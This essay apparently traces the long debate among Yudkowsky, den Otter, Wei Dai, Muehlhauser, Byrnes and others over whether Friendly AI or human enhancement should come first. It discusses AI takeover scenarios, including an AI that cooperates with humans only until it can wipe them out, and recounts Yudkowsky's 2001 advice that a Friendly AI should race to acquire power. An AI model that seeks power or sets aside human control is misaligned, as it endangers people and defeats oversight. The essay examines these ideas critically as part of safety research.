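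Two years later Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a benevolent AI, explained why he distrusted people with power. He imagined four equally able candidates for chief of a prehistoric tribe. The first admits he wants the perks, and the second promises to do about as well as anyone else. The third promises to do far better than the others and wrongly believes it, while the fourth makes the same promise but is lying. The tribe is good at spotting lies, so it chooses the third. Over many generations, this favours people who seek power and sincerely believe they do so for everyone's good. If Yudkowsky was right, a volunteer for the first wave could pass a perfect lie-detector test and still become a tyrant.

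That is also an argument for having more than one upload. Yudkowsky accepted that groups of humans are often more trustworthy than individuals, because a person's excuses are less likely to fool other people. But the members can only restrain one another while they are roughly equal. *Creating Friendly AI* includes Michael M. Butler's remark, drawing on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work, that cooperation depends on rough parity between the players.

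Uploading everyone together makes them equal only at the start. If one upload improves by 10% with each upgrade and another by 11%, the second is about two and a half times as capable as the first after 100 upgrades, and more than ninety times as capable after 500. Even a small difference in talent or luck would eventually give someone control, unless improvement reached the same limit for everyone.

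Den Otter suggested that non-sentient AIs could, up to a point, stop any upload from getting ahead of the others, but admitted that "sooner or later it's every upload for himself". His suggestion also brings back the problem he was trying to avoid, because AIs that can hold back thousands of minds, each trying to become superintelligent, would have to be extremely powerful, and someone would have to make sure they were safe.

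A larger group isn't necessarily safer either. Yudkowsky compared a world of many independent superintelligences to turning over a deck of cards, where sooner or later the ace of spades comes up. A single aggressor could destroy everyone without an adequate defence. His argument was about AIs, but it also applies to 6,000 uploads, especially if they have joined a project whose founder thinks total control is the rational goal.

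### Altruism as the default

Yudkowsky told den Otter that even from a strictly selfish standpoint he would "rather trust an AI than *me*". He thought that whatever anyone wanted to preserve in a superintelligence was more likely to be present in a clean, elegant AI than in a messy human. Den Otter answered that the AI would also start out as a "no doubt flawed" human creation, so he saw no reason to trust it more than its programmers, let alone more than himself.

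Yudkowsky replied sarcastically that evolution was of course "WAY more trusty than a human designer", especially at producing something it had never aimed for, such as a mind that can be upgraded. This is a good answer about the mind's structure, but it doesn't address values. Evolution gave most humans some concern for other people, however unreliable, while a programmer has to build that concern into an AI from scratch.

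In 1999 Yudkowsky didn't think the programmer had to build altruism into an AI. He called altruism "the default state of intelligence" and said that selfishness was a more complex emotion that took work. By altruism he meant doing what is right, without the human feelings of love and honour, which he expected a superintelligence to lose. When den Otter objected that this was just common sense, Yudkowsky restated his view, saying that a system that chooses between options, and assumes that one choice is probably better than another, will produce choices even if it starts with no goals.

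The argument has a large gap. A machine could assume that some choice is better and have no way of discovering which one. Even if it found an answer, the argument doesn't imply that the answer would include keeping humans alive. Yudkowsky was right that an AI needn't be selfish, but an AI without selfish goals wouldn't necessarily be altruistic.

He didn't claim to know that it would be. His 50% estimate averaged the days when he thought the chance was 10% and the days when he thought it was 70%. He also pointed out that no superintelligence had consumed the Earth, although some galaxies were far older than ours, and said he couldn't find any theory of superintelligences' motives that fitted the evidence. Den Otter suggested that we might be the first intelligent species.

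Yudkowsky argued that den Otter had at most a 1% chance of being among the first six uploads, while even a pessimist should give AI a 10% chance of being benevolent, so AI was ten times the better bet. This makes some sense for someone who cares only about his own survival and expects no mercy from other people's uploads. For everyone else, the relevant comparison is between the 10% and the chance that the uploads would be benevolent, which Yudkowsky didn't estimate.

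More importantly, Yudkowsky wasn't trying to save humanity. He thought AI was its best chance, but wrote that it was "not my job" to care whether it survived. In another message that day, he said he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right" and would let the first superintelligences decide whether to replace people or upload them. He would oppose anyone who tried to program human extinction into an AI, but also anyone who insisted on human survival at all costs. If den Otter became a Power, Yudkowsky would accept his word on the matter too. So someone who wanted humans to survive had little reason to share Yudkowsky's trust in AI.

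### *Creating Friendly AI*

The Singularity Institute launched *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001, after Yudkowsky circulated a version for comment on Extropians. By then he had dropped the idea that a mind would be good by default, and an AI that started killing people would now clearly count as a failure. In the paper's design, programmers make Friendliness the AI's only ultimate goal, and its other goals, including self-improvement, are means to that.

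Yudkowsky kept the other half of the 1999 argument, that a goal system centred on oneself is something evolution added to minds, so an AI won't have one unless somebody builds it in. He now wrote that an AI "isn't selfish or altruistic; an AI is an AI". He thought it would also lack the human tendency to abuse power, so a Friendly AI should race to acquire as much power as it could. He said this advice was "strictly contingent" on power corrupting only humans.

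But an AI can be dangerous without being selfish or corrupt. Den Otter had argued that survival is useful for almost any goal. In 1999 Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of most goals, but denied that it made survival an end in itself. In *Creating Friendly AI* he gave the example of an AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake. It would cooperate with people while they could help or hurt it, but he expected it to lose that motive once AIs were able to wipe humanity out. Den Otter was right to worry that a superintelligence might kill people, even though he was wrong about why it might.

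Yudkowsky also argued in the document against uploading humans first. He wrote that even someone with a working uploading device should prefer a Friendly AI, because the AI ought to be blatantly more trustworthy than any human or group of humans. He proposed to check this with "wisdom tournaments", in which a version of the AI has to make good moral decisions with half its brain shut down, while working from false information and with biases deliberately introduced. He would consider the AI ready if it easily passed tests that would have broken Gandhi.

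This compares an ordinary human with an AI that has already met the highest possible standard. Nobody had such an AI, and Yudkowsky allowed for launching a less thoroughly tested one if the extra risk was small next to the danger of nanotechnological war or an Unfriendly AI. That less tested AI might not be safer than an upload.

He was still very confident. He hoped to succeed without coming near the first set of safety margins, and he expected a young AI to find and correct its programmers' mistakes, even ones hidden in its source code. This was his new answer to den Otter's point about flawed creations. The answer works if the AI already wants to be corrected in the right direction, but a mistake in what it wants could also affect which mistakes it chooses to fix.

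Bill Hibbard criticised the document in *SIAI critique*, posted to SL4 and to another list devoted to general AI. When someone defended the institute's guidelines by saying they were about minds that derive their own values, Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from values. His objection applies even better to Yudkowsky's position in 1999, when he hoped that a machine with no initial goals would make good choices.

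### Late 2002 and after

By his own account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky lost his confidence in late 2002. He had believed that the Singularity was invulnerable and would be too smart to go wrong if humanity survived long enough to reach it. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure". He then realized that even the best project in the world could kill everyone, so he was not "being graded on a curve". From then on, he thought the only safe rule was not to proceed until he knew he could do so safely.

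He wrote this six years later, and people often remember their changes of mind as neater than they were. But the 2001 document does show the confidence he later described. He also kept revising his account of what a Friendly AI should be trying to do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave a new one, joked that it would last until an unexpected insight in late June, and then added that the insight had taken two days. By June 2006 he was warning Hibbard on SL4 about what he saw as a general problem with supervised learning and reinforcement, which train a machine with examples and rewards.

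The change hardly affects his case against uploads. Whether or not AIs are naturally good, a brain is just as hard to upgrade safely and people are just as likely to abuse power. His claim that only a Power could upgrade a human faithfully is still a guess.

Yudkowsky's reason for trusting an AI more than himself is much weaker. It depended at first on the AI arriving at good goals on its own, and later on programmers getting those goals right by a comfortable margin. Without either assumption, den Otter's remark about flawed human creations is one of the strongest in the exchange, and Yudkowsky would have had trouble disagreeing with it in 2008.

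AI has turned out differently from what either man expected. Yudkowsky was comparing messy humans with a clean AI whose designers understood its parts. Today's leading AI systems are huge neural networks trained on data, and nobody fully understands how they work inside. They are easier to copy and test than a person, but they lack much of the advantage in documentation that Yudkowsky was counting on.

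Most of these objections are also much weaker against modest enhancement. Someone who gets a little sharper from a drug keeps the same basic brain and can't outgrow everyone else by upgrading five hundred times.

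## Which should come first when both difficulties are unknown?

Neither side knew how hard it would be to build a safe AI or a much cleverer human, but they had to choose what to work on. In July 1999 Yudkowsky tried to settle the choice with the calculation that made AI a ten times better bet, although its two percentages, 10% for AI and 1% for human enhancement, measure different things.

The 1% was an extremely optimistic estimate of den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload. Yudkowsky's starting figure was one in a billion, which is each person's chance if six places are shared among six billion people, roughly the world's population in 1999. Neither number accounts for whether uploading would work or whether it would arrive before a war. The 10% is the chance that an AI would be benevolent if somebody built one, and doesn't account for whether anybody will.

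To compare the projects fairly, den Otter would multiply each one's chance of finishing in time by his chance of surviving the result. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving before a catastrophe and uploading has a 10% chance. If the AI has a 10% chance of being benevolent, den Otter has a 3% chance of survival. If only the uploads survive, uploading gives him a 0.1% chance when his chance of a place in the group is 1%, but a 5% chance when it is 50%. The answer depends almost entirely on his chance of a place, and he had a reasonable case for raising that figure, since he didn't care whether the group had six members or 6,000 and thought hardly anyone else would want to join.

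Den Otter estimated the overall chance of survival at over 10% for everyone and up to 50% for participants, already allowing for the speed of AI and nanotechnology. That makes his estimates the right kind of number, but he didn't say how he got them. His 10% isn't comparable to Yudkowsky's 10%, because Yudkowsky's assumes that the AI exists.

They also disagreed about which odds people could change. Yudkowsky accused den Otter of favouring the 1% because it looked like something he could increase, whereas the probability of a friendly superintelligence was "absolute". Den Otter replied that AI researchers were themselves influencing the odds. Yudkowsky didn't hold for long that the chance of benevolence was fixed, since he would have had no reason to write *Creating Friendly AI* if design couldn't raise it.

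Finally, den Otter didn't consider all disasters equally bad. He thought most people would survive even a full-scale nuclear war, and that humanity could probably fight back against runaway nanotechnology, but that a malevolent AI would kill everybody. If so, it could be worth accepting a higher risk of war to lower the risk from AI. Yudkowsky thought that slowing things down would raise the chance of planetary destruction far more than it would help den Otter. They couldn't settle this without agreeing on how many people would survive a nanotechnological war.

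### The 747 and the bird

Yudkowsky (2008) made a more careful case, this time without odds, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The draft dates from 31 August 2006, according to a Korean translation on MIRI's website. He asked whether enhancing humans first was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid getting attached to an option that didn't exist.

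He began with an extreme plan, in which researchers scan people into computers neuron by neuron and slowly upgrade them until they are superintelligent. The computer would need far more power than the brain, because it would have to simulate every biological accident that affects thought. The scan would probably require advanced nanotechnology, which could also build a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains combined. For years before the first complete scan, neuroscientists would have had extremely detailed pictures of working brain circuits. Nobody could upgrade the upload without understanding how the parts of the brain contribute to intelligence. At each step, somebody would already have more than enough computing power, and probably enough science, to build an AI.

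Yudkowsky compared enhancing humans first to enlarging a living bird to the size of a 747. Building an airliner from scratch is hard, but starting with something that already flies doesn't remove the need to learn aerodynamics. He thought it would be easier to build the 747 and then have it upgrade the bird, meaning to build a Friendly AI and then have it enhance humans.

This argument is much better than Yudkowsky's 1999 assertion that only a Power could upgrade a human, because it explains why the knowledge needed for an upgrade would also help people build an AI. But it doesn't show that they could build a *Friendly* one, and it applies mostly to uploading, as he acknowledged when he called the case "deliberately extreme".

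He objected to modest enhancement for a different reason. Raising an average person to an IQ of 140 does little for the world's hardest problems, because people with that IQ already exist. Caffeine won't make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein, so the same effort might be better spent finding an extremely smart living person and asking them to help. But someone much smarter than any human could go mad, or turn out to be evil and clever enough to write a self-improving AI. Enhancement would therefore start to be useful at about the level where he thought it became seriously dangerous.

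But he had softened his view of humans as a starting point. He now wrote that a nice human begins with all the moral complexity that makes a decision friendly, while the advantage of an AI is that its designers can build it for stable self-improvement.

Yudkowsky then considered that he might be wrong about the relative difficulty. If AI is much harder than enhancement, he argued, working on Friendly AI does no harm, because the enhanced humans will arrive anyway. If AI is easier, waiting for them could be fatal. That left only a "relatively small region of possibility" in which deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help. He was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and said he might switch jobs if somebody found a safe, powerful and easy way to augment people.

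Ben Goertzel had been even less certain about the difficulty. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), which drew partly on discussions on SL4, he wrote that it was scientifically "hard to tell" whether modifying brains or genomes was easier than creating a general AI. He favoured AI on practical grounds, because many people would refuse to have their brains or their children's genes modified, so the improvements would spread slowly, while a small group could build an AI that affected everybody. Slow uptake is a serious problem for Goertzel's version of enhancement, which was meant to make humanity in general less destructive, but it matters much less if the aim is to produce a few dozen exceptional researchers.

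Goertzel also expected progress in one field to help the other, since a detailed understanding of the brain would let programmers imitate it. But he didn't want to rush into a self-improving AI, and proposed experimenting with less capable systems first. If the results were frightening, he thought people should build a stable AI guardian to hold back dangerous technologies while research continued slowly.

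### Wei Dai's objection

By 2011 SL4 was nearly silent, and the argument had moved to LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. Wei Dai objected there that Yudkowsky's two cases treated AI as a single project with a single difficulty. Friendly AI can't be easier than Unfriendly AI, because it has to be just as powerful and also have the right goals. Dai thought humans seemed "just barely smart enough" to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and that it would be surprising if the same intelligence was enough to build a friendly one.

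He proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, while trying to delay all significant AI work until they grew up. Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, noted that the idea wasn't original. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had discussed this route in 1993, and Carl Shulman had written about repeated embryo selection in 2009. Another LessWrong member, Justin Shovelain, had circulated a paper arguing for enhancement first, and Dai reported that most of its two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed.

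Cloning von Neumann would avoid most of the problems in the bird analogy, because nobody has to understand how his brain worked to clone him, and the clone's brain would stay within the range that evolution has already produced.

Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly over whether Friendly AI research was harmless. Dai thought it would take resources from enhancement, and that the researchers' ideas and code would leak to people who cared less about safety. He also thought that announcing the project would encourage others to compete. The researchers might build an Unfriendly AI by accident, he argued, and they would find it awkward to campaign against AI while building one.

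An example with invented numbers shows where the two men differ. Suppose each project would take the following number of years from today if nobody changed their plans.

| | Enhanced researchers | Unfriendly AI | Friendly AI, without enhanced researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement is easiest | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| AI is easiest | 60 | 20 | 25 |
| Dai's case | 30 | 35 | 100 |

If enhancement is easiest, the enhanced researchers have 40 years before anyone can build an Unfriendly AI. If ordinary researchers start today, they will have done 20 of the 80 years' work by the time the enhanced researchers take over. The enhanced researchers will then have to work one and a half times as fast as ordinary ones, instead of twice as fast if everybody waits. Starting early helps, as Yudkowsky said, provided it doesn't also speed up Unfriendly AI.

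If AI is easiest, waiting for enhanced researchers would be a terrible mistake, because they would arrive 40 years too late. Friendly AI would also be late, by five years, but extra money and talent might close that gap.

In Dai's case, ordinary researchers have no realistic chance of finishing Friendly AI in time. If their work leaks and brings Unfriendly AI forward by ten years, it arrives in year 25, five years before the enhanced researchers who might have prevented the disaster. If the same people instead worked on enhancement and on delaying AI, the enhanced researchers could arrive in year 25 and Unfriendly AI in year 40. The enhanced researchers would then have 15 years to do a job that would have taken ordinary researchers 100, so they would need to work almost seven times as fast or delay AI further.

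Dai's case is a gap in the 2006 argument. Yudkowsky had said that waiting helps only in a small range of possibilities, but a small range can still be the most likely one, and neither he nor Dai gave probabilities. Dai pointed out that the difficulty of enhancement is logically independent of that of Unfriendly AI, and inferred that enhancement was more likely than Friendly AI to be fast enough. But independence only means that enhancement could come first, and it could also take a century.

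### What would smarter people do?

Even if enhanced researchers arrive in time, they have to be good enough and choose the right project. One LessWrong member asked Dai for evidence that people of von Neumann's ability would be even twice as likely to make AI friendly, given that somebody was going to build it. He suspected Dai overestimated the value of intelligence. Dai replied that if the problem was too dangerous for such people, they would probably realise it and look for a more indirect approach, such as producing even smarter people.

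Another member argued that knowledge matters as well as intelligence. Humans eventually progressed from windmills to space shuttles, so people of ordinary ability might solve Friendly AI given enough time. Dai replied that people should plan on having a hundred years at most, because uploading or some other enhancement would probably happen by then even without a special effort. His argument is therefore about who can solve the problem before somebody else builds an AI, and it is much weaker if governments can stop AI for centuries.

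The new geniuses might also speed up AI or do nothing. A commenter pointed out that persuading them to reduce the risk from AI is "itself an alignment problem", meaning a problem of getting a powerful agent to want what you want. Dai expected smarter people to see the danger more clearly and, because safety work would seem easier to them, to be less tempted to skip it. But he also thought that the risk of accidentally building an Unfriendly AI rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls. A small increase in intelligence would therefore raise the risk if humanity is still on the rising side.

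Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, reviewed the arguments in 2013 and leaned mildly against enhancement. He doubted that Friendly AI needed a team with IQs above 200. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could probably work it out in 50 to 150 years if they studied the right problems and weren't racing against people building Unfriendly AI. If they failed, it would probably be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that these improved with IQ beyond about 140.

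Muehlhauser's main consideration was that a powerful method of enhancement would spread and speed up economic growth and science along with AI. He leaned towards thinking a slower world had a better chance of making AI friendly. He thought it would be "awfully hard" to keep the method secret among safety researchers, unless it was so unpleasant that only they would accept it, such as a treatment with a 10% chance of causing cancer. He presented all this as a quick sketch and said that others at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with parts of it.

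One reader thought Muehlhauser's question, whether a team could build a Friendly AI, mattered less than how often a team that believed it had built one would be right. The reader expected a team with IQs over 200 to be right more often than a team with IQs of 150. This is probably the best argument for enhancement, because a team can stop if it knows it has failed.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made an objection similar to Muehlhauser's in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Existing geniuses mostly don't work on making AI safe, and he thought they had done more to advance dangerous AI. More geniuses would by default speed everything up and lead to the same result sooner. A few thousand super-geniuses also wouldn't necessarily be in charge, since millions of people are already smarter than those who run countries and AI companies. Parents could perhaps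 select embryos for truth-seeking as well as intelligence, but the science for that doesn't exist yet, and Byrnes saw no reason to expect parents to want it.

The behaviour of today's geniuses is the only evidence anyone has, and it favours Byrnes. It's weak evidence about a small group chosen for their caution, trained for the job and paid to do nothing else, but quite good evidence against expecting enhancement to help if anyone can buy it.

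### "Back off and augment"

Yudkowsky now puts enhancement first. He has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", rather than back off and find a clever theory. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Why would making humans smarter help?*, he and Soares call enhancement the most promising option they know of for after AI development is shut down. They don't want humanity to rely on a single approach, which Mark Walker also warned Yudkowsky against in 2001.

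Yudkowsky and Soares no longer think that people of present ability can be trusted to know when they have solved the problem. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and reach the point where they succeed whenever they expect to. Muehlhauser's reader had suggested the same advantage, which nobody has tested because no such people exist. Byrnes's observation that intelligence and good judgement about AI don't seem closely linked is a reason to doubt it.

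Yudkowsky and Soares also say that humans come "pre-aligned", with the same basic social motives as everyone else. In 1999 Yudkowsky had said he would trust an AI more than himself. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because he was then talking about people who turn into superintelligences, while he and Soares only want researchers who are clever enough to design a safe superintelligence and whose brains are built much like ours. They admit that such a group might seize power, but think the risk is manageable if the members start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly and they work in a well-designed institution.

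*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, invites biotechnology researchers, investors and policymakers to get in touch. Part of its case, the reverse of Muehlhauser's, is that if smarter people sped up science and medicine, there would be less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancing people beyond Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that the enhanced researchers would need years or decades without competition. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) estimates that large-scale enhancement is 15 to 30 years away and that the children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, so they would begin contributing between about 2060 and 2075, though a small programme could start earlier.

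The plan therefore depends on stopping AI for a very long time. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that halting a technology tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy", which fails if a single party refuses to cooperate. He still thinks a single reckless developer could kill everyone, but he now recommends a strategy he once considered close to hopeless, because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

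Neither article mentions the 2006 chapter or explains why he changed his mind about the order, but people close to MIRI give a fairly consistent account. According to one participant in the 2025 discussion, the institute deliberately changed its aim around 2016, from an AI that would act on humanity's behalf to a limited AI that could stabilise the world. A team, probably of uploads, could then solve the full problem later. An employee, giving a personal view in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Another reply to Dai gave the difficulty of alignment as the reason the researchers moved to other work.

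If this account is right, Yudkowsky changed his mind because making AI safe proved harder than he had hoped, not because enhancement got easier. That supports Dai's guess about the relative difficulty of friendly and unfriendly AI. It's much less clear that Dai was right about the harm of trying to build Friendly AI. Byrnes doubted that MIRI's attempt had sped up the race much. DeepMind was founded after Yudkowsky introduced Shane Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, but Byrnes thought this came from Yudkowsky's publicity and networking, which Yudkowsky could have done without trying to build an AI.

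In the discussion of *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, Dai criticised MIRI for planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Another participant replied that the plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was to understand the theory, without which there was nothing to build. Dai answered that a former MIRI researcher had told him some time after 2016 that the institute was recruiting for a serious push towards general AI.

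Dai also suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about Friendly AI is why so few people took up enhancement after 2011, though he says he has no direct evidence. Another participant in the 2025 discussion gave a different explanation. When he argued that somebody should fund enhancement, people told him they thought MIRI was already working on it.
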